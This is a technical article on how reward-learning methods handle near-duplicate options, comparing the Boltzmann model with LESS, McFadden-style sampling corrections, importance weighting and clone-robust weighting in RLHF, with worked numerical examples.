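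Rearranging his formula shows that the Boltzmann odds divided by the LESS odds equal N₂ / N₁, where N₁ is the average size of the cluster that a person with θ₁ would choose from if she followed LESS, and N₂ is the same average for θ₂. The Boltzmann learner therefore puts more weight on θ₁ than the LESS learner does exactly when people with θ₁ choose from smaller clusters, on average, than people with θ₂.

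With only two clusters, the claim always holds. If a choice of the smaller cluster favours θ₁ under LESS, people with θ₁ choose that cluster more often than people with θ₂, so N₁ must be below N₂. The same reasoning works with any number of clusters if the unchosen ones are all the same size and the chosen one is smaller. The claim can therefore fail only when there are at least three clusters and the unchosen ones differ in size.

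### A counterexample with three clusters

The three clusters, c, d and e, have exponentiated rewards of 3, 1 and 4 under θ₁, and of 1 each under θ₂. The learner starts with even odds on θ₁ and θ₂, and the person chooses c.

| Learner | Sizes of c, d, e | Probability of choosing c under θ₁ | Probability of choosing c under θ₂ | Odds of θ₁ over θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | any | 0.375 | 0.333 | 1.125 |
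| Boltzmann | 1, 10, 1 | 0.176 | 0.083 | 2.12 |
| Boltzmann | 1, 1, 10 | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.82 |
| Boltzmann | 10, 1, 1 | 0.857 | 0.833 | 1.03 |

In the second and third rows, c is equally sparse, with one member out of twelve, and the Boltzmann model gives it a lower probability than LESS does under both values of θ. When d is the large cluster, the Boltzmann learner moves in the same direction as the LESS learner but too far. When e is the large cluster, it moves in the opposite direction and favours θ₂. In the last row, c is the large cluster, and the Boltzmann learner learns too little, as Bobu and colleagues predict.

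The average cluster sizes explain the reversal. N₂ is 4 in both cases, but N₁ is 2.1 when d is large and 5.5 when e is large, because a person with θ₁ likes e best and chooses it half the time under LESS. With two members in e and one in each of the others, the Boltzmann learner's odds are exactly even, and with three or more they favour θ₂. However many members e has, the odds never fall below 0.75, so one such choice cannot mislead the learner much.

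A reward with a single feature produces these numbers. Option c has a feature value of 1.10, d has 0 and e has 1.39, while θ₁ puts a weight of one on the feature and θ₂ a weight of zero. The feature could be a path's distance from an obstacle. The person takes path c, which keeps a good distance but slightly less than the widest path, e. If ten of the twelve paths are like e, the average distance at θ = 0 is 1.25. Her path is closer to the obstacle than that, so the Boltzmann learner treats it as a sign that she doesn't care about distance. If ten paths are like d instead, the average is 0.21, and the learner treats the same choice as strong evidence that she does care.

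The error depends on how crowded the demonstration's own region is and on where the crowd lies relative to the demonstration. The Boltzmann learner can learn too much even from a choice in a fairly large cluster. With cluster sizes of 6, 10 and 1, c is larger than average, but the Boltzmann learner's odds are 1.59, well above the 1.125 of LESS.

### How a mismatch accumulates

With several demonstrations, the bound of 0.75 no longer holds. In this example, e has ten members, c and d have one each, and each teacher gives 24 demonstrations in exactly the proportions its model predicts. A LESS teacher with θ₁ chooses c nine times, d three times and e twelve times. A Boltzmann teacher with θ₂ chooses c twice, d twice and e twenty times. Both learners start with even odds.

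| Teacher | True parameters | LESS learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | θ₁ | 20 to 1 for the truth | 106 to 1 against the truth |
| Boltzmann | θ₂ | 592 to 1 against the truth | 3.5 to 1 for the truth |

In the first row, the Boltzmann learner predicts that a person with θ₁ will choose e 91% of the time and a person with θ₂ 83% of the time. The LESS teacher chooses e only half the time, which is closer to the prediction for θ₂. In the second row, the LESS learner predicts that e will be chosen half the time under θ₁ and a third of the time under θ₂. The Boltzmann teacher chooses e 83% of the time only because e has ten members, but the LESS learner infers a preference for the feature. In both rows, more demonstrations would make the mismatched learner more certain of the wrong answer.

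A mismatch between teacher and learner does not always hurt. A LESS teacher with θ₂ chooses each cluster eight times out of 24. The LESS learner then has odds of 39 to 1 for the truth. The mismatched Boltzmann learner has odds of about 81,000 to 1, which is more confidence than the demonstrations justify. If Bobu and colleagues had used a single true reward, the peculiarities of that reward might have decided which learner did better. They used eight true rewards, which makes this less likely.

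### Features the learner does not have

A LESS learner needs the features that make two options similar or different to a person in order to compute densities. Bobu and colleagues also tested a learner that lacks two of these features. Without a relevant feature, the learner can mistake options that a person sees as different for copies and give them too little weight.

In the worst case Bobu and colleagues describe, the learner lacks a feature that separates all the options. The person then sees no near-duplicates, so her choices follow the Boltzmann model, but the learner still groups options by the features it has. This pairs a Boltzmann teacher with a LESS learner, which in the example above ended with odds of 592 to 1 against the truth. The harm depends on the groups being unequal. If the remaining features make every option look equally crowded, the densities cancel and LESS gives the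 Boltzmann prediction, which is correct in this case.

Smaller gaps can also matter. Suppose people divide the ten members of e into groups using a feature the learner lacks. With two groups, the correct odds after a choice of c are exactly even, and the LESS learner's 1.125 is closer than the Boltzmann learner's 0.82. With three groups, the correct odds are 0.94, and the Boltzmann learner is closer. In this example, missing one three-way distinction among ten options makes the LESS learner do worse than the model it was meant to improve on.

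Including a feature that people ignore causes the opposite error. The learner then distinguishes between options that people treat as copies, so LESS behaves more like the Boltzmann model.

### LESS since 2020

Few studies since 2020 seem to have tested LESS. The slides for Stanford's *Reward Models* lecture present it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites it, but the experiment concerns other assumptions about how people teach robots. Sixty people watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into holes, and pushed it onto a better course when they thought it was about to fail. The robot was on course to succeed in 25% of trials for half of them and in 75% for the other half. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the unreliable robot and to give the reliable one unnecessary corrections. Their response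 to a motion therefore depended on the robot's record, which neither the Boltzmann model nor LESS includes.

Work on reward inference in 2026 still relies on the plain Boltzmann model. *MAVRL* (2026), which infers rewards from several types of feedback, uses the model to generate simulated demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the model to interpret both demonstrations and comparisons. Experiments with a simulated teacher that follows the Boltzmann model cannot show how a method would handle people who group similar options.

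For demonstrations, both papers apply the formula to single actions instead of whole trajectories, which changes the effect of near-duplicates. The teacher in *MAVRL* picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β Q*), where Q* is the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the first step goes either left or right, and the right side later divides into three routes, each as good as the single left route. The number of good routes does not affect Q*, so this teacher goes left half the time, as LESS predicts.

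The soft Bellman equation, which Pitis derives from axioms about choice, instead values a state at (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q), with the sum over the available actions. Three equally good routes therefore make the right side worth (ln 3)/β more than a single route would, and the probability of going left falls to 1/4. The teacher that uses Q* also goes left with probability 1/4 if each of the four routes begins with a different action, so whether near-duplicates distort its choice depends on where the routes branch.

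Comparisons between two options avoid the problem if the choice set contains only the two that the person sees. The density of each option is its similarity to itself plus its similarity to the other. These sums are equal, so LESS and the Boltzmann model predict the same choice. Testing LESS therefore requires people to choose among three or more options. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, which works with pairs, adjusts β but does not correct for similarity. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies another way to avoid IIA, using models in which the rewards of different options can be correlated.

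People may also fall somewhere between the Boltzmann model and LESS. Pitis gives the formula for a nested logit, in which a person chooses a group of options and then a member of it. Applied to clusters of identical options, this formula multiplies a cluster's weight by its size raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives the Boltzmann model, and a power of 0 gives LESS. In the route study, three similar routes counted as about 1.3 options by the best estimate, which corresponds to a power of 0.24. The 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.1, so it is consistent with both models. The power matters in the three-cluster example with ten members in e, where a learner using a power above 0.30 would take the choice of c as evidence for θ₂.

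## A robot arm that compares a demonstration with sampled motions

A learner can compute the normaliser exactly on a small grid, but a robot arm with seven joints has too many possible motions for that. The learner instead compares a demonstration with a sample of motions, and this sample becomes its assumed choice set. Bobu and colleagues collected demonstrations on such an arm to find out how much the inferred reward depends on which motions are sampled.

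### Why the learner has to sample

A learner can sum over every path on a grid without listing them all, because paths share squares. It adds up the contributions of all the paths that reach a square and reuses that total for the next step. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) note in *Guided Cost Learning* that the first applications of the Boltzmann model to trajectories computed the normaliser this way, and that the method is practical only in small, discrete problems.

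An arm's joints turn continuously. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) represents each motion of a seven-joint arm as 21 successive poses. With only ten possible angles per joint, there would be ten million poses and 10¹⁴⁷ motions. The grid method would avoid listing the motions, but it would still have to evaluate up to 10¹⁴ moves between poses at every step. Ten angles per joint is also too coarse for steering a mug past a laptop.

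The learner therefore sums over a sample of motions. The same demonstration can lead to different posteriors, depending on how many of the sampled motions resemble it.

### Carrying coffee

Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 30 from their campus for three tasks in which they guided a JACO arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug from a start to a goal. In the table task, participants kept the mug close to the table so that it would not break if it slipped. In the laptop task they kept it away from a laptop, and in the human task away from their own bodies. The learner used three features in each task: the distance that mattered, one of the other two distances, and an efficiency measure based on the arm's speed.

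For each task, Bobu and colleagues drew ten sets of motions at each of five sizes: 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. Each demonstration produced ten posteriors per size under the Boltzmann model and ten under LESS. A robust model should give similar posteriors whichever set it uses. To measure this, they summed the Kullback-Leibler divergences of every posterior from every other in its group of ten. The divergence of a posterior P from another, Q, is the average of ln(P/Q) over the candidate rewards, weighted by P. It is zero if the two are identical.

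In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with sets of 10, 30 and 100 motions (p < 0.001 for each), but there was no detectable difference with 300 and 1,000 motions. LESS was also more consistent overall in the table task. Bobu and colleagues give an example with one demonstration and two sets of 100 motions. The same reward was most probable under both models with either set, but its probability changed more between sets under the Boltzmann model.

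The human task did not fit this pattern. The only significant difference was at 1,000 motions, and Bobu and colleagues do not say which model was more consistent there. They suggest that these demonstrations were more ambiguous and that the inference was harder.

They then pooled the 12 demonstrations of each task, as a designer might to learn what the average user wants. This reversed the result, making LESS the less consistent model. In the laptop task, the gap appeared with the smallest sets, and both models' divergences approached zero as the sets grew.

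Bobu and colleagues attribute the reversal to feature density. A single demonstration may fall in a crowded region of one sample and a sparse region of another, which makes the Boltzmann learner's confidence vary. Among 12 demonstrations, at least one is likely to fall in a sparse region, and the learner learns most from that one. The learner's posterior is then stable, as long as the demonstrations in sparse regions all point to the same reward.

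They did not test this explanation, and it seems incomplete. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and all the demonstrations share one sample, the evidence from 12 demonstrations depends on the gap between their average features and φ̄, the average the model predicts. Only φ̄ changes from sample to sample. For the explanation to hold, φ̄ would have to vary less under the Boltzmann model than under LESS, which does not follow from one demonstration having more influence than another.

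### Consistency without a known reward

None of these results show which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. A model can also score well by learning little. A learner that ignored the demonstration and always kept its prior would have a divergence of zero, the best possible score. Posteriors that disagree also have a lower divergence when they are less confident. If one splits 60–40 between two candidate rewards and the other splits 40–60, the divergence is 0.08. If they split 99–1 and 1–99, it is 4.5.

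The convergence at 300 and 1,000 motions has the same limitation. The two models had become about equally stable, but they could have settled on different rewards. A larger sample also does not correct for a sampler that favours certain motions. If the sampler produces nine motions on the right of the laptop for every one on the left, a set of a million will have the same imbalance as a set of a hundred, with less random variation.

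Bobu and colleagues acknowledge they could not tell whether LESS was less accurate on the pooled data or whether the Boltzmann model is preferable when there are enough varied demonstrations.

### McFadden's correction for sampled homes

Economists had dealt with sampled choice sets much earlier. A family looking for a home has too many alternatives for an analyst to list. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978), McFadden showed that the analyst can work with a subset of the homes if the calculation accounts for how the subset was sampled.

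Suppose the person chooses c from the full set C, and the analyst then draws a smaller set D that includes c. Let π(D | c) be the probability of drawing D when the choice was c. Given D, Bayes' rule makes the probability that c was the choice proportional to its Boltzmann probability times π(D | c). The normaliser over C is the same for every option and cancels, leaving

P(c | D) = exp(β r(c)) π(D | c) / Σ exp(β r(c′)) π(D | c′), where the sum runs over every option c′ in D.

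The analyst never needs to compute the full normaliser. McFadden's condition requires that, if the person had chosen any other option in D, sampling could still have produced the same D.

Suppose a city has 1,000 homes and a village has 10, all equally attractive. The Boltzmann model predicts that 99% of people will live in the city. For each person, the analyst records the chosen home and draws one at random from the other place, so every set contains one home from each. Without a correction, the analyst would infer that city homes are better by ln 100, or about 4.6 when β is 1. But π is 1/10 if the person chose the city home, because the analyst drew the other from ten village homes, and 1/1,000 if the person chose the village home. The ratio between these two values of π is 100, which accounts for the whole difference, so the corrected estimate of the difference is zero. If the analyst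 had drawn the second home at random from all the unchosen ones, π would have been the same whichever home the person chose, and the ordinary formula would have worked.

McFadden's proof concerns what happens as the number of observed choices grows, but the robot arm may have only one demonstration to learn from. *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives* (Dekker, Bansal and Huo, 2021) extends the argument to posteriors and shows that his correction minimises the expected loss of information about the parameters, however many choices the analyst has. Some information is still lost because a smaller set allows fewer comparisons. The paper cites advice to sample at least an eighth of the full set and preferably a quarter, which is impossible when the full set is a continuum of motions.

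### Importance weights for trajectories

Roboticists use a related correction in inverse reinforcement learning, their name for inferring a reward from behaviour. If a sampler draws trajectory c with probability q(c), the learner can estimate the normaliser from M samples as

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(β r(c)) / q(c), where the sum runs over the sampled trajectories.

Dividing by q(c) is called importance weighting. If the sampler draws one trajectory ten times as often as another, each draw of the first gets a tenth of the weight. In a continuous space, q is a probability density.

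Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used these weights so that a learner would not need a model of how its actions change the world. They tested their method on a simulated grid of 50 by 50 squares, where they knew the true reward. It recovered a similar reward from ten demonstrations and ten uniformly sampled trajectories.

The weights cannot make up for motions that the sampler almost never draws. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) notes that the estimate can have very high variance if the sampler fails to cover some high-reward motions. Finn and colleagues address this by alternating between updating the reward using the current samples and retraining the sampler to produce motions that are good under the updated reward.

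They compared this method with that of Boularias and colleagues on a real robot. With their method, the robot placed a plate in a dish rack in every trial and moved 84.7% of the almonds from one cup to another. With the older method, it never placed the plate successfully and moved 10% of the almonds. When they used the learned reward to replan the pouring for new cup positions, the robot moved 34% of the almonds. They attribute this drop to the sampler, which had drawn mostly motions near the demonstrated ones and so left the reward unreliable elsewhere.

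Finn and colleagues also tested the method without the weights, using a simulated moving point whose true distribution of trajectories they knew. The learner still recovered the average trajectory but substantially overestimated how much trajectories vary. When the batches of samples were small, they also had to add the demonstrations to them. Otherwise the demonstrated motions did not appear in the normaliser, and the learner could keep improving its fit by raising their reward.

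### Two remedies with different aims

Importance weighting and LESS both reduce the influence of the sampler, but they are designed to give different answers. In one example, an arm can move past a laptop using any of 1,000 motions on the right or 100 on the left, all equally good. One sampler draws 50 motions from each side, and another draws 90 from the right and 10 from the left. In this example, LESS treats the motions on each side as copies of one another.

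| Model | Predicted share going right, 50–50 sample | Predicted share going right, 90–10 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, no weights | 50% | 90% |
| Boltzmann, importance weights | 91% | 91% |
| LESS | 50% | 50% |

The unweighted model's prediction depends on which motions are sampled. The other two models each give the same prediction with every sampler, but their predictions differ by 41 percentage points. Importance weighting recovers the Boltzmann model over the full space, in which going right is ten times as likely as going left because there are ten times as many motions on the right. If people treat those motions as near-duplicates, importance weighting reproduces the Boltzmann model's error more precisely. McFadden's correction has the same limit, since his proof assumes that the Boltzmann model holds for the full set.

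LESS changes the model itself by dividing each motion's weight by its feature density. Bobu and colleagues say this makes the weighted density roughly uniform across feature space. The divisor is used in the same way as q in importance weighting, but the learner estimates it from the features of the sampled motions, without using any information about how the sampler works.

### The base measure

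The difference between the remedies lies in the weight that options carry before the learner considers their reward. This weight is called the base measure. With m(c) for the base measure of option c, all these models have the form

P(c | θ) = m(c) exp(β r(c)) / Σ m(c′) exp(β r(c′)).

If all rewards are equal, the person picks each option with probability proportional to m. The ordinary Boltzmann model sets m to 1 for every option in the choice set, and LESS sets it to 1 / D(c), where D(c) is the feature density. A learner that sums over samples without weighting them effectively uses the sampler's probabilities as m.

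Boularias and colleagues explicitly include a base measure, given by the trajectories that a chosen baseline policy would produce. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) show in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this method and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are the same model with different base measures. The latter is the standard version of the Boltzmann model for trajectories, and its base measure uses only the probabilities of the environment's responses to actions. If all trajectories have the same length, this is equivalent to using a baseline policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

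The method used to generate a set of motions can also act as a base measure. Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 motions from 5,000 random pairs of start and goal positions. They connected each pair with a straight line in the space of joint angles, then smoothly deformed each line in ten random ways. Their simulated person chooses demonstrations from part of this set using a version of the Boltzmann model with a separate β for each feature. If every β were zero, the simulated person would still mostly choose variations on straight lines, because the set contains little else.

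### Changing the units of a feature

LESS's base measure depends on distances between features, and so on the units in which the designer records them. Suppose the arm has three possible motions:

- Motion a passes 20 cm from the laptop and 20 cm above the table.
- Motion b passes 20 cm from the laptop and 40 cm above the table.
- Motion c passes 40 cm from the laptop and 40 cm above the table.

Under θ₁, the person likes both distance and height, and the exponentiated rewards of a, b and c are 1, 2 and 3. Under θ₂, she is indifferent to both, and all three are 1. The learner starts by giving θ₁ and θ₂ equal probability, then sees her choose b. The LESS bandwidth σ is 1. The reward parameters change with the units so that every reward stays the same.

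| Unit for distance from laptop | Unit for height | Motions that LESS groups | LESS odds of θ₁ over θ₂ | Boltzmann odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cm | cm | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| cm | m | a and b | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| m | cm | b and c | 1.14 | 1.00 |

Under LESS, the choice is evidence against θ₁ when one feature is recorded in metres and evidence for θ₁ when the other is, even though the motions, the rewards and the person's choice are identical in every row. Refitting σ to the three motions, excluding each motion's similarity to itself, gives odds of 0.95 and 1.06, so the effect is weaker but still present. All the features share one bandwidth, which can compensate for rescaling them all together but not for rescaling only one. Dividing each feature by its spread would remove the dependence on units, but the spread depends on which motions are in the sample.

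The Boltzmann model avoids this problem here because the example has a finite list of options, each of which counts once. In a continuous space it also needs a base measure m, and whether m is uniform depends on the coordinates. Suppose the arm moves a mug one metre in anywhere from one to four seconds, and the person does not care how long it takes. If m is uniform over durations, the model predicts that a third of her motions will take less than two seconds. If m is uniform over speeds, from 0.25 to 1 metre per second, it predicts two thirds. An arm designer must similarly choose between a measure that is uniform over joint angles and one that is uniform over hand positions. Importance weighting cannot replace this choice, because the learner needs the coordinates before it can correct for the sampler.

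No base measure is neutral, but choice data can show which one fits people best. McFadden reports a study by Steven Lerman of where people in Washington, D.C. chose to live. Lerman treated each census tract as a group of homes and estimated the power to which group size is raised. His estimate was 0.49, with a standard error of 0.09, compared with 1 in the Boltzmann model and 0 in LESS. A tract with 100 times as many homes as another therefore counted roughly ten times as much. Lerman's estimate falls within the wide interval from the route study.

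## Near-duplicate answers in training language models from comparisons

A developer who trains a language model on human feedback controls the choice set. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a rater picks the one she prefers, and a learner fits a reward to many such choices. The developer then trains the model to write answers with a high reward. This procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its usual choice model is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer x to answer y with probability

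P(x ≻ y) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))].

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β absorbed into the reward. LESS makes the same predictions for pairs. The rater sees both answers, so the learner has the right choice set. Near-duplicates can still distort the reward, because they change which comparisons are in the dataset.

### Lists of more than two answers

The Boltzmann model obeys IIA, so the duplicates problem returns when raters choose from longer lists. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) replaces the car and the two buses with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline".

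Their simplest model has two kinds of answer, and each rater picks at random among the answers of the kind she likes. Suppose 60% of raters like the first kind, and a list contains two answers of that kind and one of the other. Each of the two popular answers gets 30% of the choices and the unpopular one gets 40%, so a Boltzmann learner gives the unpopular answer the higher reward, by ln(4/3), or 0.29. The learner correctly gives the popular answer the higher reward, by ln(3/2), or 0.41, when the list has one answer of each kind.

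Xu and colleagues derive a formula for when this reversal happens in a large dataset. Suppose 80% of the language model's answers are of the popular kind. With two answers per list, the learner favours that kind if more than 50% of raters like it. With three answers the threshold is 60%, with four it is 66%, and it approaches 80% as the lists grow. The threshold is also higher when the language model already matches the majority's taste more closely.

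They tested the prediction on the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", using concise answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also acted as the raters, with instructions that favoured informative answers 70% of the time, and it chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time however many answers were listed. A reward model trained on 800 pairs, each with one answer from each model, predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs. When trained instead on lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. The arithmetic is the same as in the route study. Three answers that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% that go to the single GPT-3.5 answer.

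Some training methods fail even when raters compare only two answers at a time. Inclusive learning, which Xu and colleagues examine, has no separate reward model and uses the log probability of an answer as its reward. If 60% of raters prefer the first kind of answer, the method makes each answer of that kind 1.5 times as probable as each answer of the other kind. With 10 possible answers of the first kind and 100 of the second, the first kind has a total probability of 15/115, or 13%. Near-duplicates affect this total even if no rater sees them, because the model could still write them. Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase them.

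Standard RLHF avoids this failure. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the ideal case, RLHF multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by an exponential of its reward. Paraphrases of an answer share its starting probability, so their number has no further effect at this stage.

### When duplicates affect paired comparisons

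A learner that fits a Bradley-Terry reward to comparisons minimises a sum with one term for each pair of answers. Each term is a measure of how badly the reward predicts choices between the two answers, multiplied by how often the pair appears in the dataset. If a single reward predicts every pair correctly, it minimises every term at once, however often each pair appears. In that case, duplicates do not bias the estimate in the limit of many comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, note that when all the data come from one Bradley-Terry rater, the estimate converges to that rater's true reward.

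Raters with different tastes break this condition. Each may follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but their pooled choices usually do not, so the learner has to compromise between pairs and gives more weight to those that appear more often. The same can happen with a single rater if the reward model is too simple to represent her preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward built as a weighted sum of features can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less, because other comparisons dominate the fit.

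If the reward model is flexible enough to score each answer separately, the compromise has a simple form. At the best fit, the following holds for every answer x:

average of P(x ≻ y) predicted by r = average share of raters who prefer x to y, where both averages run over the opponents y in the dataset.

An answer's predicted win rate rises with its reward, so the learner ranks answers by their average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda score. Duplicating an answer makes it a more frequent opponent, which favors the answers that beat it most often.

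### Curry, pasta and two salads

Suppose a language model suggests curry, pasta or salad for dinner. Seventy percent of the raters like curry best, then pasta, then salad. The other 30% dislike spicy food and prefer pasta, then salad, then curry. Each rater picks whichever of two dishes she ranks higher, and raters compare every pair of suggestions equally often. The developer then adds a second salad suggestion that rewords the first.

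| Dataset | Curry's average win rate | Pasta's average win rate | Reward of curry minus reward of pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, pasta, one salad | 70% | 65% | +0.16 |
| Curry, pasta, two salads | 70% | 77% | −0.27 |

The learner ranks curry first when the dataset contains one salad, but adding a second salad makes it rank pasta first, even though 70% of raters still prefer curry to pasta. Everybody prefers pasta to salad, so the second salad adds more comparisons that pasta always wins. It also reduces comparisons between curry and pasta from a third of the dataset to a sixth.

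In this example, with n salads in the dataset, curry comes first only if the larger group makes up more than (n + 1) / (n + 2) of the raters. This threshold is 67% with one salad, 75% with two and 92% with ten. Such a reversal requires at least three distinct answers. With only curry and salads, a single Bradley-Terry reward would fit all the pooled choices, and copies would not cause a reversal.

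### Robustness to approximate clones

Voting theorists have long studied whether adding a copy of a candidate can change who wins an election. Procaccia and colleagues adapt the idea to reward learning. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as the embedding that a language model computes from its text, and call an added answer an approximate clone if its features are very close to those of an existing one. A learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of answers and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one has two consequences:

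- The reward of every existing answer changes by at most δ.
- The new answer and the one it resembles get rewards within δ of each other.

The definition assumes representative datasets, in which the observed share of raters who prefer x to y equals the share in the population, both before and after a near-duplicate is added. It is stricter than the election version because the whole reward function, not just the winner, has to stay almost the same.

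Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard regularised maximum likelihood, which is the Bradley-Terry fit described above with a small penalty on large rewards, is not robust. The penalty guarantees that a solution exists even when raters disagree. The counterexample has three answers, a, b and c, and three groups of raters. Each group gives its favourite answer a reward of ln 100, its second choice ln 10 and its last choice 0. The largest group, with 40% of raters, ranks the answers a, b, c, while another 30% rank them c, a, b and the remaining 30% rank them b, c, a. Counting a tie of each answer with itself, the win rates sum to 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c to the dataset changes the sums to 2.04 for a, 2.14 for b and 1.91 for each c, so the answer with the highest fitted reward changes from a to b.

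A developer could prevent this by merging exact copies before training, but generated answers rarely repeat word for word. Merging near-duplicates would require a similarity threshold, which would treat answers just above it very differently from answers just below it.

A robust method can still learn the wrong reward. In the dinner example, the fit with one salad predicts that 54% of raters prefer curry to pasta, when 70% do. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that, when raters differ, no method can always recover their average reward, even from unlimited comparisons. For example, in one population, every rater values answer b ln 2 (0.69) more than answer a. In another, half the raters value b 6.91 more than a, and the other half value it 0.69 less. Raters choose b two thirds of the time in both populations, but the average difference in reward is 0.69 in the first and 3.11 in the second.

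### Weighting answers by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues repair the standard method by weighting the answers. They give each answer x in the dataset a weight w(x), equal to the share of the space S of all possible answers that lies closer to x than to any other answer in the dataset. Exact copies split their share evenly. The learner then multiplies the term for each pair x, y by w(x) w(y), and x's part of the penalty by w(x).

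Their illustration uses a square with sides of length 1 and answers at three of its corners. The answers at (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have a weight of 0.375, and the one at (1, 0) has 0.25. Adding a clone of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) lowers the weight of (0, 0) to 0.34 and that of (1, 0) to 0.24. The weight of (1, 1) falls to 0.025, and the clone has 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, not far above the 0.375 that (1, 1) had before the clone was added.

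The weighted fit satisfies the same kind of equation as before, but each opponent y now counts in proportion to w(y). A clone wins and loses against the same answers as the original, so only their combined weight matters, and adding a close enough clone barely changes that weight. In the dinner example, two identical salads share the weight of one, so the learner infers the same rewards as it would from one salad.

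The proof of robustness requires that raters give similar rewards to answers with similar features, that the dataset is representative, and that it includes every pair of answers. Datasets used in practice are far from meeting the last condition, because an answer written for one comparison may never appear in another. Procaccia and colleagues suggest sorting such answers into clusters and treating each cluster as one answer.

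Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that two neighbouring answers can get completely different weights, as happens in the square. This does little harm with unlimited data, because the neighbours have nearly the same win rates, but it wastes comparisons when data is limited. If the original at (1, 1) and its clone have equally many comparisons, the original's count about 6% as much as the clone's.

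An even split is not always possible either. For example, one answer may be far from a tight cluster of three that has half the total weight. If the three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6 by symmetry. If two are much closer to each other than to the third, those two should share one portion, so they get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. This remains true however small the cluster is, so a rule that preserves the total weight of every group must sometimes give one of two almost identical answers twice the weight of the other. Berriaud and Wattenhofer give up exact preservation. They instead require that close neighbours have similar weights and that adding a clone barely affects the weights of answers beyond a fixed distance.

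### Descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and it simulated three types of rater, who made up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. The types ranked the topics in the same cyclic pattern as the counterexample, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. A second dataset added descriptions that focused on restaurants, which closely resemble those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and the researchers averaged the results of 20 training runs.

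The standard method gave romance the highest average reward in the first dataset and art the highest in the second. With the weighted method, the average rewards of the three topics were roughly the same in both. To estimate the weights, Procaccia and colleagues drew 100,000 random points from a high-dimensional cube and recorded which answer was closest to each. Romance also stayed first in both datasets when they drew the points from a smaller space around the observed answers.

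The reversal under the standard method follows from the design. If the simulated raters always obeyed their instructions, and comparisons within a topic counted as even, romance would win 53% of its comparisons in the first dataset and art 50%. With restaurants included, romance would win 50% and art 55%. The experiment shows that the effect still occurs when a neural network learns the reward from text, and that the weights can remove it. It does not measure how often real datasets contain such an imbalance, and Procaccia and colleagues make no claim about that. They expect that answers to a plain request to describe Paris would divide less sharply into topics.

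### Comparison with LESS

Both methods reduce the influence of options in crowded regions, but they apply the reduction to different quantities. When a rater prefers x to y, LESS assigns her choice the log probability

r(x) − ln D(x) − ln[exp(r(x)) / D(x) + exp(r(y)) / D(y)],

where D is the feature density. The weighted method instead adds this to the total that the learner maximises:

w(x) w(y) × {r(x) − ln[exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))]}.

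| | LESS | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|
| What the correction changes | The probability of a choice | The influence of a comparison on the fit |
| Measure of crowding | Sum of similarities to the available options | Share of the answer space closest to the answer |
| Weight of an isolated option | Has an upper limit | Grows with the empty space around it |
| What the designer chooses | Features and bandwidth | Features and answer space |
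| Assumption about people | They group similar options | Each follows the Bradley-Terry model, but their tastes may differ |

The two corrections address different problems. LESS does not change the predictions for pairs, so it does not correct the imbalance in the dataset. Computing D over the whole dataset would make the problem worse. The learner would predict that a rater chooses salad less often because the dataset contains two salads, although she sees only one at a time, and it would raise salad's inferred reward by ln 2 to fit her choices. The weighted method does not correct for duplicates within a list of three or more options, because its weights do not change the predicted probability of a choice.

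A developer could, however, exchange the measures of crowding, for example by using 1/D, computed over the dataset, in place of w. Procaccia and colleagues say that other weighting schemes may work better than theirs and leave the comparison to future experiments.

### Whether the number of similar answers carries information

One objection to down-weighting duplicates is that their number may matter. If a language model suggests salad most of the time, an answer that nearly everyone prefers to salad improves on what users now get. The average win rate against the model's own answers measures this improvement, and counting salad once would understate it.

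Halpern and colleagues, including Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, take the opposite view in their review. They argue that the number of variants is often arbitrary and reflects how developers sample and filter answers as much as preferences. A developer who removes half the salads changes the reward without learning anything new about the raters. This argument is strong when the goal is to learn what people prefer in general. It is weaker when the goal is to improve on the current model, provided that answers appear in the dataset in the same proportions as the model writes them.

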